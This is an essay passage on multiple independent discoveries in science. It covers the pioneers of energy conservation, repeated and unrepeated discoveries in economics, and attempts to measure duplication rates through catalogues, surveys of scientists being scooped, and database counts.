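| A general principle with quantitative applications | Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, 1842–47 |
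| Heat and work can be exchanged at a fixed rate, with a figure for the rate | Sadi Carnot, before 1832; Marc Séguin, 1839; Karl Holtzmann, 1845; Gustave Hirn, 1854 |
| A single "force" takes many forms, and nothing creates or destroys it | Karl Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig, 1837–44 |

Their starting points were very different. Joule, a brewer's son in Manchester, built electric motors and wanted to know how much work he could get from the zinc that their batteries consumed. This led him to measure how much heat a given amount of work produces. Mayer, a physician on a Dutch ship off Java, and Helmholtz, a surgeon in the Prussian army, both thought about how animals produce heat. Carnot wanted to know the most work that any heat engine could deliver. Grove gave lectures with an apparatus in which light fell on a photographic plate and caused a chemical change.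 This change drove an electric current, which moved a magnetic needle and heated a metal coil.

Kuhn explained the coincidence by three factors. Scientists had discovered many *conversion processes*, in which one natural power produces another, as when an electric current deflects a magnet. Many of these scientists were concerned with engines, and so with how much work an engine could get from a given amount of fuel. And some had absorbed *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic philosophy influential in the German-speaking countries that regarded all the powers of nature as forms of one underlying cause.

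Later historians accept little of this explanation. Katzir (2019), in *Employment Before Formulation*, reports that physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, so these do not explain why the principle emerged in the 1840s. Closer study also found no important contributor with a real connection to Naturphilosophie. Most historians still accept the concern with engines as part of the explanation, though it did not influence Helmholtz. *The Conservation of Energy*, a textbook chapter, treats engines and conversion processes as parts of the same interest in getting work out of nature efficiently.

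*Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a July 2026 conference of historians of science in Edinburgh, expands the list to 20 pioneers and replaces most of the triggers. According to the paper, the most important trigger was that many scientists had come to think of heat as the motion of molecules, and of light and radiant heat as motion in an ether that fills space. They could then apply the conservation of living force to heat, which mechanics had previously ignored. The paper keeps a version of Kuhn's first factor, particularly the many effects that experimenters obtained with Volta's battery, and adds the measurements of how much work is equivalent to a given amount of heat.

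These new triggers are close to being part of a paradigm. If most of the 20 thought of nature as particles in motion and knew the same theorem about such particles, they shared a method even though they worked on different problems. Their similar results would then be less surprising, and the case would be weaker evidence against the claim that duplication depends on what researchers share.

*Kuhn Revisited* also casts doubt on their independence. Kuhn believed that Mayer, Joule and Colding each announced the principle knowing nothing of the others. According to the new paper, nearly all of the pioneers had been in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than historians had recognised. Mayer and Helmholtz were also both reacting to Liebig's confused criticism of the idea of a vital force in living things,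 which prompted them to ask where an animal's heat and work come from. Two discoveries with a common source can still be separate, but they are weaker evidence of what isolated researchers would do.

### Whether the pioneers discovered the same thing

Despite his title, Kuhn concluded that this was not really a simultaneous discovery of energy conservation. He described the episode as "the rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the experimental and conceptual elements from which others soon put the theory together. Katzir points out that Kuhn called his twelve people pioneers and avoided calling them discoverers.

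The historian Yehuda Elkana went further in 1970, arguing, in Katzir's summary, that the supposed discoverers had worked on different problems and obtained different results. An English group studied how efficiently one mechanical power could be converted into another and showed that heat is a kind of motion. A second, mostly German, group studied animal heat and the philosophical question of what nature conserves, and Helmholtz developed this work into a mathematical statement of the principle. Another historian, Crosbie Smith, rejected the idea of a discovery altogether and held that William Thomson and other scientists in northern Britain constructed energy physics, with Helmholtz merely providing a useful formulation.

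Elkana's point about different problems is weaker than the one about different results, because people can reach the same result from different problems, as mathematicians often have. Different results would be a decisive objection, but only if they are compared at the right level of detail, since no two papers have exactly the same content.

The number of discoverers ranges from three or four to 20, depending on the definition. Kipnis cites one historian who required a numerical relation between forms of energy and accepted only Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz. Another added three names to Kuhn's twelve. A third, Kenneth Caneva, concluded that Colding had no concept of energy or of its conservation, although Kuhn placed him in the group that had achieved most.

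If the twelve did find the same principle, then a brewer, a ship's physician and a steam engineer duplicated each other's work even though they were working on different problems, which counts against the main claim. If Elkana is right, their different problems led to different results, as the claim predicts, and there was no multiple discovery. Both readings can fit the same historical facts.

Those who judge the results to be the same also do so with the later theory in mind. Kuhn listed everyone who, according to contemporaries or immediate successors, had independently reached a significant part of energy conservation. He added Carnot and Hirn because people would have thought the same of them if their work had been known. Nobody could have compiled this list in 1840, because the principle that connects the names did not yet exist. Katzir counts seven terms that early writers used for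 the quantity they thought was conserved, including force, action and motive power, and *The Conservation of Energy* notes that the word "energy" came late.

Kipnis tried to reduce this hindsight by examining about 200 books and papers from the three decades after Mayer's and Joule's first announcements. These works rarely mentioned energy conservation. The most popular concept in them was the mechanical equivalent of heat, the amount of work that corresponds to a unit of heat. Of the 124 articles in which he counted names, 74 cited Joule and 41 cited Carnot, but only four cited Liebig, two Grove and one Faraday. This suggests that the third group is in Kuhn's table largely because of later readers. However, the sample concentrates on heat, which may have lowered the counts for Faraday and Grove.

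Kuhn later made a similar point about discoveries in general. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he held that a discovery is complete only when scientists have adjusted their theory so that they expect the new effect. Until then, the effect is "not quite a scientific fact at all". Who discovered the Leyden jar likewise depends on what counts as the discovery. Kleist and Cunaeus both found that a charged bottle in the hand gives a violent shock, but probably neither discovered the principle of the capacitor, in which two conductors hold opposite charges across an insulator.

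A narrow enough description can avoid much of this. Joule and Carnot both gave a figure for the work equivalent to a given amount of heat, and their figures are easy to compare. In 1845 Joule reported that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as 890 pounds could do in falling one foot. Carnot's unpublished notes gave 370 kilogram-metres of work for the heat that warms a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius.

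| Source | Distance a weight must fall to warm an equal weight of water by 1 °C |
|---|---|
| Carnot, unpublished notes, by 1832 | 370 metres |
| Joule, 1845 | 488 metres |
| Modern value | 427 metres |

Both figures are within 15% of the modern value, and one can call this a multiple discovery without deciding whether either man had a concept of energy. This still involves some theory, because calculating such a figure makes sense only to somebody who thinks that work and heat exchange at a fixed rate. Carnot seems to have calculated his after he gave up the idea that heat is a fluid.

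A better test of replaceability is whether physicists could have used one result in place of the other. Carnot's figure became public only in 1878, so it could not have replaced Joule's in the 1840s. Mayer's could have, since he had published it and, if *Kuhn Revisited* is right, a fair number of people knew about it. Kuhn deliberately ignored influence because he wanted to explain why these ideas appeared when they did. Someone estimating how much the world would have lost without Joule would use a shorter list that includes Mayer but not Carnot.

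### Two cases and a rate

Historians discuss these two cases because they are striking coincidences, so they cannot show how common duplication was. For every duplicated electrical discovery like the Leyden jar, there may have been dozens that only one person made. At most, the two cases show that duplication can occur without a shared paradigm.

We can infer little about the rate of multiples from one example. Suppose early electricians made 50 discoveries of similar importance, each with the same independent chance of being a multiple. If that chance was 20%, at least one multiple was practically certain. If it was 2%, the chance of at least one was still 64%. Finding an example therefore favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.6, which is very weak evidence for a tenfold difference.

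Both cases also come from fields that later developed a successful theory, which helped historians match one person's result with another's. A field that never developed one might have had just as many duplicates without anyone recognising them.

Whitty complains that nobody is systematically answering questions about the causes and trends of multiple discoveries, even in mathematics, where it is comparatively easy to tell whether two theorems are the same. To estimate how often discoveries are duplicated, a researcher would have to list a field's discoveries first, without regard to how many people made each, and then search for duplicates.

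## Economics: which discoveries were made more than once

Nobody has made such a list for economics, but Niehans (1992) searched its history both for discoveries that several people made (multiples) and for those that nobody repeated (singletons). *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie*, which he published in an English version in 1995, gives about thirty examples of multiples and four of singletons. Some of the multiples are small theorems derived from a theory that economists all knew. The singletons are large ideas, and most of them opened a new framework. One would expect this pattern if shared theories cause duplication, but some of the singletons are doubtful and several important cases don't fit.

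### Theorems that were in the air

John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) taught economists to calculate how a change in spending affects national income. If people spend 80% of any extra income, whoever receives an extra £100 of government spending will spend £80 of it, whoever receives that £80 will spend £64, and so on. National income rises by £500 in total.

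The *balanced-budget theorem* states that extra government spending stimulates the economy even if extra taxes pay for all of it. If people spend £80 of every extra £100 they receive, £100 of government spending raises national income by £500. A £100 tax lowers it by only £400, because people would have saved £20 of the money. Income therefore rises by £100. Anyone who had learned Keynes's method could derive this in a few lines.

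About half a dozen economists discovered the balanced-budget multiplier theorem within a very short time, roughly five years after Keynes's *General Theory*. According to Niehans, Jørgen Gelting published it first, but in Danish, and economists abroad did not notice. William Salant and Paul Samuelson found it next but did not publish their work. Poor communication therefore accounts for some of the repetition.

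The *golden rule* of saving is that people can consume the most when a growing economy saves just enough to make the interest rate equal to the growth rate. An economy that saves too little has few machines and produces little, while one that saves too much produces a lot but uses most of it to build more machines.

Suppose output per worker is the square root of capital per worker, and the workforce grows by 5% a year. Investment must then be at least 5% of capital each year, or capital per worker will fall.

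| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Investment needed | Left to consume | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.25% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5% |
| 144 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.2% |

Six authors found the golden rule around 1961–62: Jacques Desrousseaux, Edmund Phelps, Maurice Allais, James Meade, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Trevor Swan. Niehans thinks that anyone working on growth theory at the time was likely to come across it, and that so many versions appeared only because papers and dissertations take time to produce. The standard growth model was then only about five years old. An obvious use for it was to find the best rate of saving, which takes one step of calculus.

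These cases fit his general view that economists advance mainly by repairing logical faults in existing theory. In Keynes's theory, for example, firms invest but productive capacity stays the same, which cannot be true for long. This contradiction led to modern growth theory. If Roy Harrod had not developed his growth model in 1939, Erik Lundberg or Evsey Domar would have. Everyone who learns a theory can find its faults, so many people have a reason to repair the same fault.

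Niehans did not think Kuhn's account suited economics, because in that account new theories grow out of a conflict between the old theory and observation. Only one of the multiples Niehans discussed began with an observation. Economists shared models but almost no established facts, and the models seem to have been enough to produce multiples.

### Four discoveries that nobody seems to have repeated

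A discovery may be made only once simply because news of it spread widely or because nobody wanted it. Niehans therefore looked for results that proved very important but that other economists long ignored and did not rediscover.

Niehans's earliest example is Richard Cantillon's land theory of value, from the first half of the eighteenth century. Cantillon traced the price of every good to the area of land needed, directly or indirectly, to produce it. The theory was consistent and, under its narrow assumptions, correct. Niehans believes economists from Quesnay to Marx could have avoided errors if they had understood it. They did not, so Cantillon's discovery, like Mendel's, had little effect.

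Wassily Leontief developed *input-output analysis* in the 1930s. It records how much each industry buys from every other, so that a planner can calculate how much more steel and coal the country needs to build more cars. Niehans saw no sign that anybody else would have invented it, but he regarded it as an imperfect forerunner of *linear programming*, a more general method for finding the best plan when resources are limited and all the relationships are proportional. Without Leontief, he thought, economists would have gone straight to linear programming, losing a useful planning tool but probably not the theory that followed.

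John von Neumann founded *game theory*, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, in a 1928 paper. Few noticed it until the economist Oskar Morgenstern persuaded him to develop it into a book, which appeared in 1944. The French mathematician Émile Borel had published several notes on games between 1921 and 1927, so Niehans went too far in writing that nobody else at the time showed signs of pursuing a similar approach. Borel considered two players who choose at random between strategies, each in proportions that limit the damage the other can do. He showed that such proportions exist in some small games, but at first he doubted that they always do. Von Neumann proved that they exist in every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

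Borel had the question and part of the answer, and another mathematician might well have finished the proof within a few years. It is much less clear that anyone would have turned it into a theory for economists, which even von Neumann did only when Morgenstern pressed him.

The fourth singleton is John Muth's theory of *rational expectations* (1961). Economists had often assumed that people forecast prices by applying a fixed rule to past prices. Muth assumed instead that people in an economic model make the forecasts that the model implies, so they forecast as well as the economist who built it. Economists made little use of the idea for ten years, until Robert Lucas and others turned it into the dominant approach in macroeconomics.

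Historians have often overlooked Edwin Mills, who presented a similar theory of *implicit expectations* at the same meeting as Muth, in Washington in December 1959. Both tied people's forecasts to actual outcomes, but Mills treated the forecast as the outcome plus a random error, whereas Muth treated the outcome as the forecast plus a random error. This difference can be tested, because forecasts should vary more than outcomes if Mills is right and less if Muth is. Mills's theory also lacked the requirement that forecasts agree with the model, which was the part Lucas needed. It is at most a partial duplicate of Muth's, but we can no longer safely say that Muth was the only one working on the problem.

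### Repetition without a shared theory

Over the centuries, people have also rediscovered some economic ideas without any theory to guide them. One is diminishing utility, the idea that each extra loaf of bread is worth less to its owner than the one before. It helps explain why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive, although water is far more useful. Most people already have plenty of water, so they will pay little for more.

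According to Cowen (2026), in *The Marginal Revolution*, Galileo was the first person known to have solved this puzzle, in 1632. He remarked that if soil were as scarce as jewels, a prince would give a cartload of gold for enough to plant a jasmine. He was defending the dignity of the earth in a dispute about astronomy and probably did not know that he had stated a principle of economics. Economists ignored both him and some Spanish theologians who had the same idea.

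Niehans considers it a mistake to search for precursors here, because anyone of average intelligence can easily work out the principle any day. He thinks the writers of the Old Testament must have known it. According to Zafirovski, the English economist Alfred Marshall similarly remarked that earlier economists had found it "too obvious" to mention. Another everyday insight is that more money in circulation raises prices. *Multiple discoveries in economics* (Bochenek, 2009) includes a formal version of this insight, the quantity theory of money, among ideas discovered repeatedly because scholars did not communicate.

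These repetitions are evidence against any simple claim that people without a shared theory seldom duplicate each other's work. They are consistent with the expectation that such people will duplicate whatever is easiest to find. But they provide little evidence about difficult results, and a researcher who wants to be hard to replace can usually tell when anyone could get an insight from an everyday experience such as shopping.

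Marginal utility theory is a more serious problem for the claim, because it was difficult, founded a new framework and had several discoverers. Its central result, *Gossen's second law*, is that a person gets the most out of an income by dividing it so that the last pound spent on each good brings the same satisfaction. If the last pound spent on cheese brought more than the last pound spent on beans, the person would be better off buying more cheese and fewer beans. Hermann Heinrich Gossen published the law in Germany in 1854, but hardly anyone read his book, which Niehans blames partly on its lack of chapters and a table of contents. William Stanley Jevons rediscovered the law in England in 1871, and Léon Walras found it in Switzerland and published it in 1874.

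Textbooks usually name Jevons, Walras and the Austrian Carl Menger as the three independent founders of the *Marginal Revolution*. Little united them beforehand. Soares (2009) reports an argument that economists had no international community for exchanging knowledge until the end of the nineteenth century. If the three nevertheless made the same discovery, their case is an important exception to the claim that fields without a shared paradigm duplicate less research.

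### Jaffé's case against the three founders

William Jaffé, in *Menger, Jevons and Walras De-Homogenized* (1976), argued that the three men had different aims and produced different theories. Jevons began with Jeremy Bentham's idea of a calculus of pleasure and pain and wanted to make it an exact science. Walras disliked utilitarianism. From 1860 he worked for more than twelve years on how prices in many connected markets settle together, without using marginal utility. He needed something to explain why people trade, and his father had left him the unsolved problem of how scarcity causes value. Late in 1872, Paul Piccard, a professor of mechanics at Lausanne, showed him the necessary mathematics, and Walras added marginal utility to the theory of markets he already had.

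Menger differed more from Jevons and Walras than they did from each other. He rejected mathematics as a method of discovery and represented the importance of each successive satisfaction by whole numbers, so calculus can't be applied to them. He did not try to derive market prices from these numbers. The people in his theory are ill-informed and uncertain, and his markets seldom reach a definite equilibrium. Jaffé concluded that it was folly to put the three economists under one label.

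Jaffé's argument succeeds against Menger's inclusion, and Niehans agrees that Menger never reached Gossen's second law. The argument is weaker against Jevons and Walras. Jaffé accepts that their measures of marginal utility are formally identical and that Jevons stated Gossen's law before Walras did. Walras conceded Jevons's priority. The theorem itself is therefore a genuine multiple, discovered by Gossen, Jevons and Walras.

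Jevons lacked Walras's account of how all markets reach equilibrium together, which Jaffé regards as Walras's real achievement. This account may also have been discovered more than once. According to Niehans, the American economist Irving Fisher wrote down a similar system before he read Walras's. Fisher was working some twenty years later, when marginal utility was already well known, so his version is closer to a duplicate made within a shared theory.

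As with Kuhn's pioneers of energy conservation, the number of discoverers depends on how much of each person's work must match the others' to count as the same discovery. But Gossen's law can be written as an equation, so historians can at least determine whose work included it.

Linear programming also had more than one founder. Leonid Kantorovich developed it in Stalin's Soviet Union, and Tjalling Koopmans and George Dantzig developed it independently of him in the United States. They lived under opposed political systems but had similar mathematical training, and Kantorovich and Koopmans were both interested in economic planning. Niehans found many duplicate discoveries that crossed ideological lines. A paternalistic German landowner, an American moralist and a Swedish radical who went to prison for blasphemy each proposed the theory that a worker's wage equals what the last worker adds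 to output. Even bitter political disagreement evidently does little to prevent duplication among people who use the same techniques.

### Patinkin's rule about central messages

The dispute over who anticipated Keynes produced an explicit rule for deciding when two theories are the same. Within about a year of the *General Theory*, the Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin claimed that he and others in Stockholm had developed a surprisingly similar analysis. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki claimed he had published the book's main arguments in Polish in 1933. Patinkin (1982), in *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, concluded that this was not a simultaneous discovery in Merton's sense.

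His rule is that an earlier work anticipates a later one only if they have the same *central message*. A similar remark made in passing, or as part of a different argument, does not count. In his encyclopedia entry *Keynes, John Maynard* (1987), Patinkin identifies the central message of the *General Theory* as the idea that a fall in output can itself bring the economy to equilibrium. Suppose people want to save £20 million more than firms want to invest. Firms cannot sell everything they make, so they produce less, and incomes fall. If people save 20p less for each £1 of income they lose, saving falls by the necessary £20 million once income has fallen by £100 million. The decline then stops, possibly with many people out of work.

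The rule excludes even Keynes's own earlier book, the *Treatise on Money* (1930), in which he imagined a community that grows bananas and starts a thrift campaign. Output falls, but excess saving does not shrink with it, so the decline continues until everybody starves, the campaign ends or something raises investment. Patinkin infers that Keynes had not yet understood that falling output could eliminate the excess saving.

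Patinkin (1979) applied the same test to the rivals in *On the Relation between Keynesian Economics and the “Stockholm School”*. He looked for the idea in what the Swedes had written before 1934 and did not find it. They wrote mainly about how interest rates affect prices. Kalecki came closer because he was concerned with output, but Patinkin held that Kalecki's central message was about investment cycles. Kalecki assumed that planned saving and investment were always equal, so there was no gap between them for a fall in output to close.

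The rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what the central message is. Patinkin lists several other readings of Keynes, among them that his main contribution was the multiplier, his treatment of uncertainty or his support for public works. With a different choice, a different set of economists would have anticipated him. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that the rule ignores the sociology of knowledge and leaves no way to analyse economists who anticipated much of what Keynes wrote but had a different central message. Its example is a group of German economists who developed and applied Keynesian theories before 1936 but then rejected parts of the *General Theory*.

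The rule is a reasonable test of who should get credit for a theory, because an idea that is central to a book is more likely to reach readers who can use it. Galileo's remark about jewels and soil did not help economists, because he did not make it the basis of anything.

Comparing published texts is a poor test of whether Keynes was replaceable, since that depends on what others would have written next. In a recollection published in the New York Review of Books, an acquaintance of Kalecki reported his account of taking a year's leave to write his own general theory. Somebody in Stockholm gave him Keynes's book, and he found that it was the one he had intended to write. He spent three days in bed. A story that a disappointed man told years later is weak evidence about an unwritten book, but if it is roughly true, Keynes's publication prevented a multiple discovery, as Merton thought often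 happens.

### How long the second discovery took

When nobody reads a discovery, the field develops much as it would have without its author. The time until somebody else finds the same result is therefore an estimate of how much later it would have been found without the first discoverer. Niehans did not make this calculation, but his examples include the dates needed for it.

| Result | First discovery | Next discovery | Years between |
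|---|---|---|---|
| How too low an interest rate keeps prices rising | Thornton, 1802 | Wicksell, 1898 | 96 |
| Most of the theory of the profit-maximising firm | Cournot, 1838 | Chamberlin and Robinson, 1933 | 95 |
| Workers and machines earn what the last one adds to output | Thünen, 1850 | Clark, 1890 | 40 |
| How a public utility should set its prices to cover its costs | Ramsey, 1927 | Boiteux, 1951 | 24 |
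| Splitting the effect of a price change into two parts | Slutsky, 1915 | Hicks and Allen, 1934 | 19 |
| Gossen's second law | Gossen, 1854 | Jevons, 1871 | 17 |
| The golden rule of saving | Desrousseaux and Phelps, 1961 | Allais, Meade and Weizsäcker, 1962 | 1 |

Cournot did have one important reader, Marshall, who used his analysis but made it less clear. The figures understate the typical delay because the table cannot include results that nobody rediscovered.

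The long gaps suggest that a discovery made more than once can still be hard to replace for a generation or more. Niehans argued that even without Marx or Keynes, economic theory would have been only slightly worse off fifty years later. He may be right, but a fifty-year delay to a useful theory would still matter.

A shared theory does not guarantee a short gap either. Eugen Slutsky and Frank Ramsey both extended theories that other economists already had, yet the gaps for their results were 19 and 24 years. Slutsky wrote in Italian and used mathematics that few economists could follow. The golden rule had a shared model, easy mathematics and many economists working on growth, so we cannot tell from these cases which of the three mattered most.

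The contrast between duplicated theorems and unrepeated frameworks is also partly due to how Niehans chose his cases. He accepted a singleton only if economists had ignored it for a long time. This excluded any minor theorem that appeared in a leading journal and that everyone read at once, even if nobody else would have found it for decades. There may be hundreds of such theorems. His singletons therefore could not have included many ordinary results within a shared theory, whatever the true rate of duplication.

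Historians also tend to describe the two kinds of result at different levels of detail. The golden rule is one equation, and an author who has it counts as a discoverer regardless of what else the work contains. Game theory is a large collection of concepts, proofs and applications, and Borel had only some of them. Suppose a framework has five main elements, each with an independent 50% chance of appearing in a rival's work. The rival will have at least one of them 97% of the time but all five only 3% of the time. Frameworks would therefore seem to have been discovered only once, even if their parts were as easy to duplicate as any theorem.

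Niehans compared the history of economics to the exploration of the earth. A Roman could not have predicted the next two thousand years of geographical discoveries, but anyone with a modern globe can fairly easily explain their order. He concluded that progress can follow a necessary course that nobody can foresee. Hindsight is a problem in economics, however, because explorers had only one earth to find, while economists might have developed other theories. Niehans himself noted that economists forget theorems they have no use for, however clever. Many discoveries that were made only once have probably disappeared this way, so their rarity among the classics of economics is weak evidence that they were originally rare.

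## Catalogues and surveys that compare scientific fields

The examples from economics cannot show whether economists duplicate each other's work less than physicists do, because that would require measuring both fields in the same way. Merton proposed such a comparison in 1963, as one of eight reasons to study multiples. If the social and natural sciences had similar rates of multiples and the same kinds of rediscovery, this would be evidence that social and natural scientists work in similar ways. A difference in rates would be just as informative. Merton wanted to look for the unity of science in what scientists do, whereas philosophers had usually looked for it in the logic of science.

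Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Researchers have since compiled larger catalogues, surveyed scientists and searched databases for duplicates, but almost all of this work covers mathematics, technology and the natural sciences.

Merton did give one case from the social sciences, the theory of multiples itself. He listed Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times* among those who had noticed that multiples occur and drawn conclusions from it. He complained that people had rediscovered the idea for centuries without developing it. One would expect this in a young field if people repeat whatever is easiest to find, since anyone who knows some history of science can think of Newton and Leibniz.

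### What the catalogues contain

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later collected 264. Simonton's catalogue has 1,434, which took a decade to find by hand, according to Li and colleagues.

Niehans suggested that such counts might reveal how often scientists overlook each other's work. Suppose scientists notice two thirds of all discoveries, and somebody later repeats each one they overlook. They notice two thirds of these second discoveries too, the rest get a third discoverer, and so on. Out of 729 discoveries, 486 would then have one discoverer, 162 two, 54 three, 18 four and 6 five.

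These numbers are very close to Merton and Barber's. The table scales the model to their total of 264 multiples and adds a Poisson distribution with an average of one discoverer per problem.

| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's count | Niehans's model | Poisson distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 176 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 59 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 3 | 1 |
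| Singletons implied | not counted | 528 | 368 |

Both distributions fit well up to four discoverers, and both predict too few of the largest multiples. But they imply different numbers of singletons, so multiples make up a third of all discoveries in Niehans's model and 42% under the Poisson distribution. The catalogue does not show which figure is closer, because Merton and Barber did not count singletons.

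Niehans offered his model only as an illustration and called it primitive. It assumes that somebody always repeats an overlooked discovery, which his own four singletons contradict. It also treats poor communication as the only cause of multiples. Under this model, if scientists in a field overlook half of all discoveries, half will be multiples, whether or not the scientists agree on problems and methods. A good fit to the counts is no evidence that communication matters more than shared problems, since the Poisson distribution, which doesn't involve communication, fits about as well.

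### Lists without a denominator

Like the two cases from physics, these lists cannot show how common duplication is. As Clancy points out, their compilers did not start from a complete set of discoveries.

Not knowing how many discoveries the compilers examined is an even bigger problem for comparisons between fields. A catalogue might list 40 multiples from physics and 10 from psychology. If its compilers examined 400 discoveries in physics and 100 in psychology, the rate is 10% in both fields. If they examined 2,000 in physics and 50 in psychology, the rate is 2% in physics and 20% in psychology. Historians have also studied physics for longer and in more detail, so duplicates in physics are probably more likely to be listed.

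The compilers also looked mostly at famous discoveries. Niehans remarks that economists often solve a small problem themselves because this is quicker than looking up the answer. Economists must have worked out some minor results many times without publishing them. No catalogue will contain these duplicates, although they may be the most common kind.

Even in a large database, the estimated rate of duplication depends on which papers are included in the denominator. Bikard's search for papers that later authors cite together found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, an index of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or one pair for every 2,700 papers. But the method can detect a pair only if both papers have enough citations and the full text of several citing papers is available. If only one paper in a hundred met these conditions, the rate among detectable papers would be a hundred times higher, at one pair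 for every 27.

### Asking scientists whether somebody has scooped them

Surveys avoid this difficulty because the number of people who answer is the denominator. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities, and 89% of those he approached replied. In *Competition in Science* (1974), he reported that more than 60% of them had at least once made a discovery that somebody else published first. Clancy gives the figure as 63% and adds that this happened to 16% more than once.

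These figures are shares of scientists, so they depend on how many projects each scientist has completed. If every project has a 2.5% risk of being scooped, somebody who completes 10 projects has a 22% chance of being scooped at least once, and somebody who completes 40 has a 64% chance. A field could therefore have a high figure just because its members write many short papers. Hagstrom found that people who published a lot were more likely to have been scooped. So were people whose papers attracted many citations, even after he allowed for the number of papers, which suggests that more scientists compete on topics that turn out to be important.

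Hagstrom also asked about current work, and 1.2% of respondents said somebody had already anticipated theirs. Clancy assumes that respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects, so he doubles the figure to get a risk of about 2.5% per project. The true risk may be higher, since a scientist who drops a project after being scooped no longer counts it as current.

*For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compares Hagstrom's data on three fields with data from a similar 1998 survey. Both surveys asked scientists how concerned they were that somebody might anticipate their current research. The table gives the share who were at least slightly concerned, including those whose work somebody had already anticipated.

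| Field | 1966 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% of 316 | 81% of 80 |
| Mathematics | 60% of 275 | 68% of 38 |
| Physics | 68% of 438 | 67% of 58 |

In 1966 the three fields were within eight points of each other. Mathematicians were the least concerned about competitors, although they agree more than almost anyone else on what counts as a solution. Agreement on standards is evidently not enough to cause that concern. One explanation, consistent with the crowding model, is that mathematics has so many open problems that its researchers can spread out among them.

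The only clear change by 1998 was in biology, where the 18-point rise is too large to be a sampling accident. The rise in mathematics could easily be chance, since 68% of 38 people has a margin of error of about 15 points. The surveys also sampled different groups. Hagstrom chose scientists at universities that offered graduate degrees, while the 1998 survey used the membership lists of professional societies, and only about half of those eligible replied.

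The surveys can't separate the effect of more competitors on this rise from the effect of more similar work. Crowding could explain the rise, since biology did not acquire its first paradigm between 1966 and 1998, but experimental biologists also came to share more of their methods as molecular biology spread.

Biologists also became more secretive, which makes duplication harder to avoid. The share who did not feel safe discussing their research with everyone doing similar work rose from 55% in 1966 to 87% in 1998. In the 1998 data, concern that others would publish first was the best predictor of secrecy, and the association was about three times as strong for biologists as for mathematicians and physicists. Those data were collected at a single time, so they cannot show whether this concern causes secrecy or the reverse.

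### Why concern is a poor substitute for a rate

Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a survey in which 877 structural biologists overestimated their risk of being scooped. They put the chance at 27%, but it was actually about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations, but the actual loss was roughly a third of that.

There is no reason to think that every field exaggerates the risk ninefold, so differences in concern between fields may not reflect differences in risk. A few notorious races to publish first might frighten a whole discipline, and researchers in a field with few jobs might worry more about the same risk.

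Some scientists probably also understate their concern. Merton had a rule of thumb that if a biography describes its subject as indifferent to priority, a battle over priority will follow within a few pages. For example, a biographer of the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot quoted a eulogy according to which Charcot never thought of claiming priority, and about thirty pages later described him insisting that he had been the first to recognise a form of goitre. Scientists who think it undignified to care about priority may not admit on a questionnaire that they do, and this feeling could be stronger in some fields than in others.

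### The missing answers from sociologists

The 1998 survey came close to the comparison Merton had wanted, because its 399 respondents included sociologists. Hong and Walsh left the sociologists out of their analysis, which compared fields over time, and Hagstrom had not surveyed any in 1966. In *Connecting minds*, Walsh, Kucker and colleagues (2000) used the answers from all four disciplines, but to study email and other computer communication. They found that the use of such communication differed by field and that its biggest effect was to help integrate scientists into professional networks.

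The sociologists' answers on anticipation would be useful, but they couldn't settle much. With 100 respondents and a risk like the one Hagstrom found, we would expect only one person to report an anticipated project. If 1.2% of physicists and 0.4% of sociologists reported one, a survey would need about 1,900 people in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is nearly as many as Hagstrom surveyed in all his fields together.

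*Patterns of scientific research* (Hargens, 1975) also compared the natural and social sciences, examining social solidarity and the amount of routine in three fields, one of them political science. Routine is relevant to duplication because when scientists can foresee how to solve a problem, several of them may solve it in the same way. But a measure of routine, like a measure of concern, is not a rate of multiples, since two political scientists could do equally routine work on different elections and never duplicate each other.

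### Counting duplicates in databases

The best count comes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Structural biologists normally deposit a structure there before publishing it, and the archive keeps it confidential until publication. The archive therefore contains almost all finished work in the field, including work by teams that were not first to publish. According to Clancy, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. In the crowding model, this corresponds to only about six teams for every hundred proteins.

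In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same archive to test whether important projects attract more competition. They used facts that scientists could have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive. Structures near the top of this ranking were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a priority race than those near the bottom. These figures imply a base rate of nearly 7%, more than twice the 2.9% from the same archive, presumably because the two counts define a race differently. Teams also finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, but at lower quality.

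This is good evidence for crowding, since structural biologists share the same methods and standards whether a protein is important or obscure, and only the number of people who want the answer varies. The protein group with the most deposits had almost 50 times as many as the typical group. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they randomly varied how promising a project seemed to researchers from several fields. The researchers expected more competition for the promising projects, so the pattern is probably not limited to proteins.

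Evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to health and disease, is a younger field. Painter and colleagues, whose study Clancy describes, looked for technical terms that first appeared in the field's papers between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 terms that authors used again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year, about twice the rate for proteins.

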